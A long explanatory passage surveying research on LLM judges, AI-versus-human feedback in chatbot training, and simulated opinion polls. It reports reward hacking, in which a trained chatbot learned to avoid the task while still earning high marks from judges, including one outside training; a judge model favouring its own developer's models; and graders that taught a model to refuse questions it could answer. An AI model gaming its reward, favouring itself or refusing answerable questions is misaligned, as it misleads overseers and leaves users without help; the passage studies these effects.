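*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) shows how LLM judges' scores can correlate highly with human scores even when the judges don't distinguish well between cases. In the study, a program decides whether records from two databases match, and an LLM judge scores that decision from 0 to 10. For example, one database has an entry for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious*, and another has an entry for the whole film series. The entries share a name and a director but describe different things. Ravideshik and Kejriwal scored 102 pairs themselves, and their scores correlated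 with those of three LLM judges at 0.86 to 0.92.

Correlations between model and human scores were 0.78 to 0.87 for records that did not match, but only 0.23 to 0.41 for records that did. The overall correlation was high largely because human judges scored the two groups so differently, averaging 9.8 for matches and 1.9 for the rest. A judge that gave every match a 10 and every other pair a 2 would get an excellent overall correlation without being able to tell a strong match from a weak one.

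But this doesn't prove that the judges failed on matches, as Ravideshik and Kejriwal point out. The human scores for matches were nearly all close to 10, so there was hardly any variation for a judge to track, and there were only 50 of them.

Their larger experiment is more worrying. They measured how often a judge scored a correct decision above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The figure ranged from 12 to 87 percent, depending on the judge, prompt and data. When the researchers hid the program's decision and asked the same models whether the records matched, the models did almost perfectly on some of the same databases, though poorly where names were nearly identical. Since the new prompt also changed the task, it isn't clear which change helped. Still, a developer could reasonably have a judge work out its own answer before showing it the one to be graded.

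The *EUDAIMONIA* results show a clearer weak spot in judging whether a reply flatters the user. People agreed with one another on this 90 percent of the time, while Claude agreed with them 70 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 65 percent. The overall figures barely show this gap because flattery was only one of nine rules. The model judges agreed with each other about flattery much more than with people, with kappas of 0.68 to 0.82 between pairs of judges across the full set of replies, compared with 0.33 to 0.44 between judges and people in the smaller sample. A developer who checked one model's verdicts against another's would therefore have concluded that flattery was among the easiest things to judge.

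### Consistent judges can be consistently wrong

Developers sometimes have a judge grade the same answer several times and treat consistent scores as a good sign. Tiwari measured this consistency in two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model graded the same 300 answers three times. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak early language model. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of answers, and Qwen for 92.3 percent.

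Nine people also scored the answers, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. The judges' scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Both models scored the answers too high, Llama by 23 points and Qwen by about 10. Repeating the question shows how much chance affects a judge's score, but it doesn't reveal a consistent bias.

Current commercial judges are far more capable than these two models, so they are unlikely to do as badly. But as with Verasight's simulated Americans, more runs don't remove an error that the model repeats every time.

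Several of these repeated errors have nothing to do with quality. Ravideshik and Kejriwal cite earlier work on position bias, in which a judge's choice depends on the order of the options, and verbosity bias, in which it favours longer answers. A developer can easily detect position bias by swapping the two answers and seeing whether the verdict changes. Verbosity bias is harder to detect, since a longer answer to the tenant may be better (it mentions the deadline for complaints) or may just repeat itself. Verbosity bias becomes a bigger problem when developers train a chatbot on the judge's scores, because the chatbot can learn to pad its answers.

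Judges may also favour their own work. Claude Opus 4.6 was both a judge and a contestant in *EUDAIMONIA*, so Huang and colleagues checked whether it favoured Anthropic's models. GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude on every model, and the gap was 5.6 points wider for Anthropic's models than for the others. Part of this difference was not favouritism, because the gap was also wide for other companies' well-behaved models, and Anthropic's newer models are well behaved. But about 4 points remained unexplained for the Claude Opus models. The ranking was nearly the same with every judge, and Grok 4.7 was always first and GPT-6 Astra second.

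Models struggle to pick the best of their own attempts. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search for formulas that explain scientific data. Weaker models found formulas as good as those of the leading models during the search but submitted worse ones. When a model chose among several of its own attempts, it got only a small part of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given.

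### When the human labels are wrong

All of these comparisons treat human verdicts as the standard. This seems right for flattery, since the rule against it exists to protect people. But people can be wrong on questions of fact, like the rater who was right about only 80 of 100 programs, so a more accurate judge may agree with them less.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal could check their own scores because they knew which records matched. They had scored all of the matching pairs correctly but only 82.7 percent of the non-matching pairs. A perfect judge would have disagreed with them on the remaining 17 percent, which would have lowered the judge's correlation with their scores.

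Human raters can do worse than chance. To expand their benchmark, Huang, Zhu and colleagues had models rewrite real users' messages to chatbots, then asked seven people to pick the real message from each pair. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A judge that agreed perfectly with these raters would be wrong about seven times in ten.

Omar and colleagues could check their test of agreement with people against known answers in one dataset, which contains small photographs of things like animals and vehicles. On average, people labelled 94 percent of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. So agreement with people was a very good guide to accuracy here, probably because people rarely mislabel such photographs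 and don't all make the same mistakes.

Agreement with human judges is a bad guide to a language model's accuracy when the model shares people's mistakes, for example because confident prose impresses both. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect such errors, and neither can any other statistic based only on the model's and people's verdicts.

Some questions require expertise that few human judges have. Huang, Liu and colleagues assessed whether formulas that models had produced were scientifically valid as well as a good fit to the data. One model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics, for example, contained a peak that does not exist in nature. They wrote a checklist for each problem from the published literature, and a judge that could run code applied it. To test the judge, five scientists labelled 135 items. The judge's kappa with their majority verdict was 0.82,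 and two other judging tasks gave 0.84 and 0.77. All three values were within the range of kappas between pairs of experts.

Those are among the highest figures in this field, probably in large part because the checklist breaks a difficult expert judgment into small questions with fairly definite answers. The comparison also favours the judge a little, because the majority of five experts makes fewer mistakes than any one of them and is therefore easier to agree with. If five experts are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, any two will agree on 68 percent of yes-or-no questions, but a sixth, equally accurate expert would agree with their majority on about 77 percent. A fairer ceiling would compare each expert with the majority of the others.

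Few projects can afford five experts. Alnasser and colleagues relied on one for most of their labels, and a second expert labelled fewer than a third of the replies. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of their test for a single expert, and a small set of expert labels can also help correct a judge's totals. But with only one expert, the developer can't measure how well experts agree with each other and use that as a ceiling for the judge. If the judge's kappa with the expert is 0.6, the developer can't tell whether the judge is poor, the questions are hard or the expert was careless.

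## Can AI feedback replace human feedback in training?

An LLM judge that is good enough for testing chatbots may not be good enough for training them, because a chatbot can learn the judge's mistakes and repeat them to every user. In a test that compares two chatbots, a mistaken verdict makes the result slightly less accurate. Despite the greater risk in training, developers routinely train on AI verdicts, and in direct comparisons the results have often been as good as those from training on human verdicts.

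### Training on human preferences

Before this stage, the developer has already shown the model many examples of good answers to imitate. But ideal answers are slow to write, and most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person picks the better one.
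3. After many thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to score answers so that the ones people chose tend to score higher.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores have no natural unit. They get their meaning from a formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

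P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 50 percent. It is 73 percent if A scores one point more than B and 95 percent if A scores three points more. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.

The program fits the reward model to the choices people made. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. A choice given a probability of 73 percent has a penalty of 0.31, and one given 27 percent has a penalty of 1.31. The program repeatedly adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty.

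In step 4, the chatbot could drift into strange text that happens to score well. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot moves away from its original behaviour. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 0.2, and the chatbot has become 20 times as likely to give a certain answer as it was before. The penalty is then 0.2 × ln 20, or about 0.6, so the change is only worthwhile if that answer scores about 0.6 points better than what the chatbot would otherwise have written. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs. This method, called direct preference optimization, uses the same formula and needs the same human choices.

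Each choice between two answers contains very little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give the example of someone who asked chatbots who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it's worth checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. The reward model can only learn which of these qualities people like from many other choices.

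### What AI feedback replaces

AI feedback replaces the person in step 2 with an LLM judge. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) asked a model which of two answers was better and recorded how likely it was to reply "1" or "2", for example 60 and 40 percent. They repeated this with the order of the answers swapped and averaged the two results to cancel position bias. They trained the reward model on these percentages and did the rest of the training the same way as with human labels.

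Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic published in 2022, also starts from human judgment, but people write general principles instead of labelling individual answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives "Is the answer encouraging violence?" and "Is the answer truthful?" as examples. The model writes an answer and revises it to fit a principle from the list, usually several times. The developer then trains the model on the final versions. After that, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices train a reward model as in RLHF. Anthropic's original chatbot still learned partly from human preferences. Anthropic has kept using a constitution, though its methods have changed a lot.

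Direct scoring removes the reward model as well. Lee and colleagues had a language model rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the model was to give each, so an even split between 7 and 8 counted as 7.5. This avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from the chatbot's early answers and may score its later, different answers inaccurately. However, a large model has to grade every answer the chatbot writes in training.

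With rubric-based rewards, the judge scores each answer against a checklist written for that question. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. The checklist has hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and softer principles, such as engaging language. Usually a model writes the checklist too. One set of instructions specifies 7 to 20 items, with weights of up to 5 for essential points and negative weights for common mistakes. Breaking a vague judgment into small, nearly checkable ones makes it harder for a chatbot to score well by making a good general impression, but only if the checklist covers what matters.

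### How do the results compare?

The best-known direct comparison of human and AI feedback, by Lee and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. They used Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023, with a large model as the labeller and the smallest as the chatbot. They trained one version of the chatbot on human preferences and another on the large model's preferences, and human evaluators ranked the answers. The table shows how often the evaluators preferred the first chatbot named.

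| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct scoring against the starting model | 74% | 66% |

The differences between human and AI feedback were not statistically significant. Both made the chatbot's answers longer, which may have influenced the evaluators. Models trained with either still beat the starting model after the researchers controlled for length. Combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone.

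Evaluators judged 88 percent of answers harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76 percent from the model trained with human feedback and 64 percent from the starting model. AI feedback had its clearest advantage on this measure, though a chatbot that refused every request would score 100 percent on it.

Even when the labeller was a model of the same size as the chatbot, people preferred the trained chatbot's summaries to the starting model's 68 percent of the time. So AI feedback does more than pass on a stronger model's abilities.

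More recent comparisons also favour model-made labels, with caveats. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a tiny language model labelled Anthropic's public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. A larger model trained on these labels scored 65.9 on the study's accuracy measure, compared with 64.4 for one trained on the original human labels. Training on only the 30 percent of labels the tiny model was most confident about raised the score to 67.7.

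*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a simple classifier to label the same collection based on a language model's internal activity. In a small test, people preferred a chatbot trained on these labels 76.2 percent of the time over one trained on all 50,000 original labels.

These results don't show that models are better than careful human raters. Both studies, like Lee and colleagues' conversation tests, relied on preferences that Anthropic collected for a 2022 paper, and people disagree a lot about which response in such pairs is better. Those labels are much easier to beat than the ones a leading laboratory buys today.

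There is less evidence on rubrics and similar rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on reward criteria specific to each prompt. A majority of human evaluators preferred the trained model in 50.7 percent of comparisons and the original in 8.7 percent, and the rest were ties. A majority of four LLM judges preferred the trained model in 63.3 percent. The test was small, used evaluators who were not experts, and didn't include a chatbot trained on human preferences.

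### Noise and bias

Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. Noise means random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, and bias means errors that lean in one direction.

Suppose human raters compare 10,000 pairs of answers, the longer answer is better in half of them, and the raters make random mistakes on 30 percent of pairs. They will choose the longer answer in about 3,500 of the 5,000 pairs where it is better and in about 1,500 of the 5,000 where it is worse. That makes 5,000 out of 10,000, so the reward model learns nothing about length from the labels. The better answer still wins about 7,000 times, so the reward model learns to score better answers higher, by about 0.85 points according to the formula. The raters' mistakes weaken the signal but don't teach the model to prefer worse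 answers.

An LLM judge makes mistakes on only 10 percent of the same pairs, but always by choosing the longer answer. It picks the longer answer in all 5,000 pairs where that answer is better and in 1,000 where it is worse, or 6,000 out of 10,000. Its labels therefore reward length, and a million more of them would only strengthen the reward model's bias toward long answers. The judge agrees with the correct verdicts more often than the human raters do, 90 percent of the time compared with 70, but a chatbot trained on its verdicts will learn to pad its answers.

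Training can work even when many of the preference labels are wrong. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, trained a small model to write positive film reviews. They started with a strong model's preferences, which they treated as correct, flipped 40 percent at random, and then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs, which left about a third of the labels wrong. The trained model wrote a more positive review than the starting model 83.9 percent of the time, compared with 96.1 percent for a model trained on only correct labels.

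The best evidence on both kinds of error comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), which reports 814 experiments in training small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model got 1 point if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and half a point for "I don't know".

In one experiment, the grader accepted 35 percent of wrong answers, chosen arbitrarily. After the model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83 to 85 percent of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 to 36 percent of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. So the model had memorised individual wrong answers that happened to earn a point, rather than learning a general way to get wrong answers accepted.

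Systematic errors spread much further than random ones. One strict LLM judge accepted an answer only if it gave the answer more than a 98 percent chance of being right. It rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer only 96 percent. In training, it rejected 11 of the model's 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states.

After training, Llama 3.1 8B said "I don't know" when asked for 98 percent of the 187 other former capitals it had previously named correctly. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 percent of those it had refused, so training had not erased most of the answers. In another experiment, they used a grader about as lenient as an answer key and changed only its verdicts on the 12 training answers. The model refused to answer for 5 percent of the new former capitals when the grader accepted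 all 12 answers, and for 90 percent when it rejected them all.

A grader that rewarded long answers also made the models write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. These were small models answering trivia, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a large chatbot, but the pattern fits the rule of thumb.

A grader's knowledge, by contrast, hardly carried over to new questions. Training with the answer key, or with a much stronger model as judge, corrected only about one answer in a hundred. Yue and Vance also tried a grader with no outside knowledge, which rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its earlier attempts agreed on. On new questions, this worked about as well as the answer key. At least for teaching a model when to admit ignorance, a grader's lack of systematic bias may matter more than how much it knows.

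The weaker half of the rule is its claim that human labels have little bias. Lambert warns in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that human preferences can favour long answers, flattery and appealing openings. Human feedback can teach a model these habits, just as feedback from an AI judge can.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no real opinion and make one up on the spot, much as Zaller and Feldman described for surveys. In two collections of human ratings, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. So the rule is best read as a comparison between different people, who probably have different biases that partly cancel out, and one model, which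 applies the same bias to every label.

### Sending the hard cases to people

If models are cheap and people are less uniformly biased, it makes sense to use both. Lambert's 2026 lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* summarises work on hybrid preferences by Miranda and colleagues (2025). On broad tests that included reasoning, the best mix sent difficult pairs to people and most of the others to a model. This result is more encouraging than Lee and colleagues' attempt to combine the two, probably because the choice of pairs sent to people matters.

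The difficulty is identifying the hard pairs without asking people about all of them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has a language model label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. It uses the reward model's scores to help find groups of pairs that the language model has probably mislabelled. People label those, and the process repeats.

This should work well for errors that clash with the other labels, but it is less likely to find a consistent bias. If the judge picks the longer answer whenever it is unsure, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the biased labels will look normal. To find the bias, people would also need to label some randomly chosen pairs, including ones that look easy.

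Xia and colleagues compare human and AI labels on a small set of pairs, estimate how far the AI labels distort the training, and subtract that distortion for the whole collection. In the film-review experiment, this raised the success rate from 83.9 to 93.3 percent, close to the 96.1 percent for entirely correct labels. But they had flipped labels at random, so the experiment tested the method against noise and gives little evidence of how well it would remove the kind of bias a real judge would have.

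Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a majority vote of five judges still made the two models refuse questions about 85 and 95 percent of the former capitals they had known. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the three judges compared with it usually did too.

### Why training finds errors that testing misses

A developer measures how often an AI judge agrees with human raters on a fixed set of ordinary answers. In training, the chatbot's answers change in response to the judge's scores and move toward whatever the judge overrates.

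Suppose an AI judge grades 999 answers in 1,000 correctly but gives full marks to one odd kind of bad answer. A developer who tests the judge on 200 answers will probably miss the problem. In training, the chatbot might write eight answers to each of 10,000 questions, and about 80 of these 80,000 answers will be of the odd kind. Because they all get full marks, training makes such answers more likely, so more of them appear in the next round and get full marks again. By the end, the judge could be wrong about most of what the chatbot writes, although its agreement rate on the original test hasn't changed.

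Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. It also happens with reward models trained on human labels. Lambert describes an early experiment in which Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. A chatbot trained against one of these models at first scored higher on both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the model it was trained against no longer came with gains on the other.

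Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether agreement rates predict how well a judge works in training. They trained smaller judges to imitate the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which they used as the standard. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with the large model after this training than before.

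When a chatbot was trained with the judges that scored immediately, its training scores kept rising, but its scores from the large model eventually fell. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. But when Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the chatbot had learned to avoid the task in a way that still got high marks from the judges.

The trick even worked on a judge that played no part in the training. On a public creative-writing test graded by GPT-4.1, the trained chatbot, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. The researchers had expected the chatbot to look for tricks and added a rule against them to the judges' instructions.

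Checking one model's verdicts with another can fail in training, as it does in testing, because models share weaknesses. Stopping training early and penalising drift from the original model reduce the damage. But someone also has to read what the chatbot writes, since people may notice at once that it has stopped answering the question. Even a careful developer can miss the problem in average scores. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the models that had lost most of a category refused about as many questions they could answer as models trained with equally strict random rejections (25.5 and 26.6 per 100).

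### What developers do in 2026

According to Lambert's lecture, AI feedback "became the default" after some initial debate about whether it worked. He thinks models became reliable enough to supervise training only when GPT-4 arrived in 2023.

Cost was an obvious reason to use AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a preference label costs $1 to more than $10 from a human and less than a cent from a model. Lee and colleagues had earlier estimated that AI feedback was just over ten times cheaper.

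Human feedback also takes time to collect. Lambert says a small contract with a data company costs about $500,000 and typically delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers often discard much of the early work because of quality problems. They also need comparisons of answers from their current chatbot or a closely related model, so old labels lose value as the chatbot changes. An AI model can label a new batch as soon as the developer needs it.

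The leading laboratories still pay for human preferences and guard them as a competitive advantage. Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human labels eventually. He doubts that AI feedback will ever completely replace human labels.

It is hard for outsiders to check whether the laboratories are right. Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it. No study has compared human and AI labels across all the kinds of task that chatbots now do. Academic comparisons mostly use old public labels, which are probably worse than the ones laboratories buy. But the fact that a laboratory spends millions on human data doesn't prove that the data is worth the money.

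Lambert suggests that some of the advantage of human feedback could come from the questions people ask, or from what users do after reading an answer, rather than from the labels. An AI judge can grade the answer, but it can't observe whether the user then asks for another one or closes the page.

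## Can simulated respondents reproduce an opinion poll?

Opinion polls are a good test of simulated people because pollsters have published real answers to thousands of questions, which anyone can compare with simulated ones. So far, accuracy depends mostly on the question. Simulated Americans come within about two points of real ones on presidential approval, but they can miss by ten points or more on a question that pollsters rarely ask.

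### The first silicon sample

Silicon sampling goes back to *Out of One, Many*, which Argyle and colleagues published in 2023. They wrote short descriptions of thousands of people who had answered the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, between 2012 and 2020, and asked GPT-3 to predict each person's vote. According to the summary in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the predictions matched people's real choices 90 percent of the time.

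This was impressive for a model that nobody had trained to predict votes, but an American's vote is one of the easiest things to predict about them. The descriptions included party and ideology, and about nine in ten people who call themselves Democrats or Republicans vote for their party's presidential candidate, so a researcher could also have predicted votes well from party alone.

Later work was less encouraging. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found that simulated answers varied much less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

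### How to score a simulated poll

Researchers usually report the mean absolute error. If 40 percent of people in a real poll approve of the president, 56 percent disapprove and 4 percent don't know, and the simulated figures are 37, 58 and 5, the gaps are 3, 2 and 1 points, so the mean absolute error is 2 points.

This number is easy to misread because it depends on how many answers people can choose from. With six options, the average option gets only 17 percent of the answers, so an error of 10 points is much worse than it would be with two options. It can help to calculate the share of simulated people who would have to change their answers for the two polls to match, which is half the sum of the gaps. In the example, that share is 3 percent.

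Real polls also have sampling error, because a different 1,000 people would have given slightly different answers. If 40 percent of the public approves, the standard error for a random sample of 1,000 is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points, and the average absolute error is about 1.2 points. Across all three answers in the example, the average absolute error is about 1 point.

The sampling floor is the error a real poll of a given size would have from random sampling alone, so a simulation that gets close to it is about as accurate as a poll of that size. Morris and colleagues at Verasight estimated the floor by drawing 1,000 people at random from their own survey data, comparing the sample's answers with the full results, and repeating this 100 times.

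The floor includes only random sampling error, not the errors that arise when certain kinds of people refuse to answer, so two real pollsters will often differ by more than the floor.

### Verasight's strongest attempt

After three discouraging studies, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best simulated poll they could, which they called THESEUS. Each of its 1,000 simulated people is a composite, like the man in South Carolina, and combines a real person's census record with politics estimated from about 15,000 Verasight respondents. The profiles also include the median income, racial mix and 2020 presidential vote of each person's local area. GPT-5.4 gave its probabilities for the 16 questions, and the researchers then weighted the profiles to match both the census and the politics of the real respondents. They compared the results with the real respondents' answers.

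GPT-5.4 had no access to those answers, but the political estimates, the political weights and the benchmark all came from the same 15,000 people. The simulated sample therefore started with nearly the same mix of Democrats and Republicans as the benchmark. A company simulating someone else's poll could not count on such a close match.

The average error was 6.6 points, and it varied a lot between questions:

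| Question | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress would you vote for? | 1.8 |
| Do you approve of Trump as president? | 2.1 |
| Should high-skill immigration be easier? | 4.1 |
| Is the military operation in Iran a good use of tax money? | 4.6 |
| Do you approve of the January 6 pardons? | 5.4 |
| Should the US adopt single-payer health care? | 6.5 |
| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 |
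| Should the US deport all undocumented immigrants? | 9.2 |
| Would you consider a third-party candidate for Congress? | 10.1 |
| How should Congress trade off taxes, spending and the deficit? | 11.0 |
| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 |

On average, about 14 in every 100 simulated people would have to change their answers to match the real results. For the Venezuela question, the number is 32.

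Morris and colleagues consider the first two results competitive with a real poll of 1,000 people. That is slightly generous if the floor is about 1 point, though weighting raises the floor somewhat. They also point out that the US already has plenty of polls on these two questions, so it isn't clear what a simulated poll would add.

THESEUS did best where party, ideology and past vote nearly determine the answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 before the strike in Venezuela, so although the survey question described the strike, the model had no information about how much attention Americans had paid to it. The error on Iran was much smaller, probably because people's opinions of a president's military operation depend heavily on what they think of the president.

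Some of the error may come from the prompt. It gave GPT-5.4 expected rates of "Don't know" answers, such as 2 to 5 percent on presidential approval and up to 35 percent on obscure policies. It also listed DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third-party reform and deportation as topics on which "Don't know" should often be the most likely answer for people who follow little news. Four of the five largest errors were on questions about those topics. This could be a coincidence, since some of these topics are hard to predict anyway, but that explanation seems weaker for deportation, which most Americans have heard a lot about.

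### What made the simulation better or worse

Asking GPT-5.4 to reason step by step about each person before answering helped most, cutting the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini made little difference. Combining a GPT model with Anthropic's Claude also made little difference, which suggests that the two companies' models make similar mistakes.

A technique called anchoring also helped, especially with recent events. The researchers asked the model directly what share of the country would give each answer, then shifted every simulated person's log-odds by the same amount so that their average moved halfway toward that estimate. For example, suppose two simulated people have a 20 and a 60 percent chance of saying yes, which averages 40 percent, and the direct estimate is 60 percent. The target average is then 50 percent, and the shift changes their chances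 to about 29 and 71 percent.

An anchored poll is partly a forecast of the national result, with simulated individuals arranged to fit it. This is fine for someone who only wants the overall result, but it means the thousand profiles matter less than they seem to.

Adding current news to the prompt made the results worse on most questions. GPT-5.4 used the national picture in the news as a guide to how each person should answer, so the answers became more alike.

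Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 of the 6.6 points to errors in the estimated political attitudes and the other 3.0 to the language model. This split is rough because they got the 3.6 by comparing the estimated attitudes with real ones nationally, and an error in the number of Republicans doesn't cause an equally large error on every question.

### Why more simulated people don't help

THESEUS was hardly any more accurate with 5,000 simulated people than with 500, because they all share the model's errors. In the formula for a survey's typical error, a bigger sample shrinks only the random part:

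typical error = √(systematic error² + random error²)

Suppose a simulation's result on some question is 6 points too low on average, and its random error with 500 simulated respondents is 2 points. Its typical error is √(36 + 4), or 6.3 points. With 5,000 respondents the random error falls to 0.6, but the typical error is still 6.0. The same increase in sample size would cut the error of a real poll with no systematic error from 2 points to 0.6.

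An accurate overall result can also hide systematic errors within groups. Suppose 85 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats approve of the president, but the simulation gives 73 and 17 percent. If the two parties are the same size, overall approval is 45 percent in both cases, although the simulation is off by 12 points for each party.

THESEUS had an average error of 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents, because simulated members of both parties were too evenly split in their answers. Its average error within racial, age and educational groups was mostly 7 to 10 points.

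Poll results are less precise for small groups than for the whole sample, and pollsters can fix this by interviewing more people. But with THESEUS, the average error within party groups stayed around 11 points as the number of simulated people rose from 500 to 5,000. A campaign using it to poll Republicans on a policy would get a wrong answer with a misleadingly small margin of error.

### Familiar questions and new ones

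Models are trained on text that covers thousands of polls on Donald Trump's approval rating. When a simulation gets the rating right, the model may be using what it has learned about how different people think, or it may just be reproducing those polls. Testing it on published results can't fully separate the two.

Verasight's first study included a newer question about whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders can build more homes. The simulated respondents favoured the opposite side from real respondents, overstated support for both sides and almost never said "Don't know". Results also depended heavily on the model. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris reported average errors ranging from 4 to 23 points across models.

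Morris and Leff (2026) ran a much broader test in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* They invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, put them to 2,000 American adults, and had GPT-5.2 answer as each of those adults. On 52 single-answer questions about health care, education, technology, politics and everyday life, the model's mean absolute error was 14.5 points.

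This is worse than it sounds because the questions had about six answer options each (305 in total), so the average option received only 17 percent of the real answers. About 43 in every 100 simulated people would have to change their answers to match the real results.

The error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. It was 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones, and 30 on whether people had received inadequate medical care, which can easily differ between two people of the same age, race, income and party.

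The most accurate predictions were about politically divisive subjects, such as restricting Black Lives Matter protests (an error of 2.5 points) and whether capitalism works for the average American (3.4 points). The error was only 3.8 points on whether people would visit a theme park called "Trump Land", which doesn't exist, so GPT-5.2 is very unlikely to have memorised polls about it. But the prompt included each person's 2024 vote, which is a good predictor of who would want to go. Models can therefore do well on a new question if the prompt includes information about a person that strongly predicts the answer.

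The simulation did especially badly on questions that let people choose several answers, such as which animals they could beat in an unarmed fight. Across these questions, the simulated respondents never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 percent of real people had picked. Morris and Leff left these questions out of the 14.5-point average and recommend against simulating them.

This test used a simpler method than THESEUS. GPT-5.2 chose answers instead of giving probabilities, and it answered each question separately. THESEUS might therefore reduce the average error on the 52 questions. But all 16 THESEUS questions were about politics, and there is less reason to expect party and past votes to help predict answers to questions about doctors or online degrees.

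### Elections that hadn't happened yet

The best way to rule out a model recalling known results is to have it predict something nobody knows yet. In autumn 2026, Verasight simulated voters in 14 competitive US Senate races and finalized its forecasts five weeks before election day.

The researchers drew 1,000 personas for each state from a table of 21 million types of voter, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification. They then had GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each party. They compared these forecasts, and polling averages from the same day, with the preliminary results:

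| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses more weight than mean absolute error does. Errors of 2, 4 and 12 points have a mean absolute error of 6 but a root-mean-square error of 7.4.

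These are also errors in the margin between the two parties. If a forecast has the Republican winning 52 percent to 48 and the Democrat wins 52 to 48, the margin is off by 8 points but each candidate's share is off by only 4. So the 8.3 isn't directly comparable with the 6.6 for THESEUS.

The polls were more accurate, but 14 races are too few to show how much better polls are in general, and a difference of one correctly predicted winner means very little. Part of the gap in accuracy comes from the Republican lean. Without any lean, and with each method's scatter unchanged, the root-mean-square error would have been about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. The simulation may have leaned Republican because its personas started from the 2024 election, which Trump won, though the polls underestimated the Democrats too.

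The simulation was compared with a polling average, which is hard to match because it combines many surveys. A simulation that came this close could be useful in a race that nobody was polling. But elections should suit the method unusually well, because past results and party identification are such good predictors of votes, and most of what pollsters ask about has no comparable predictors.

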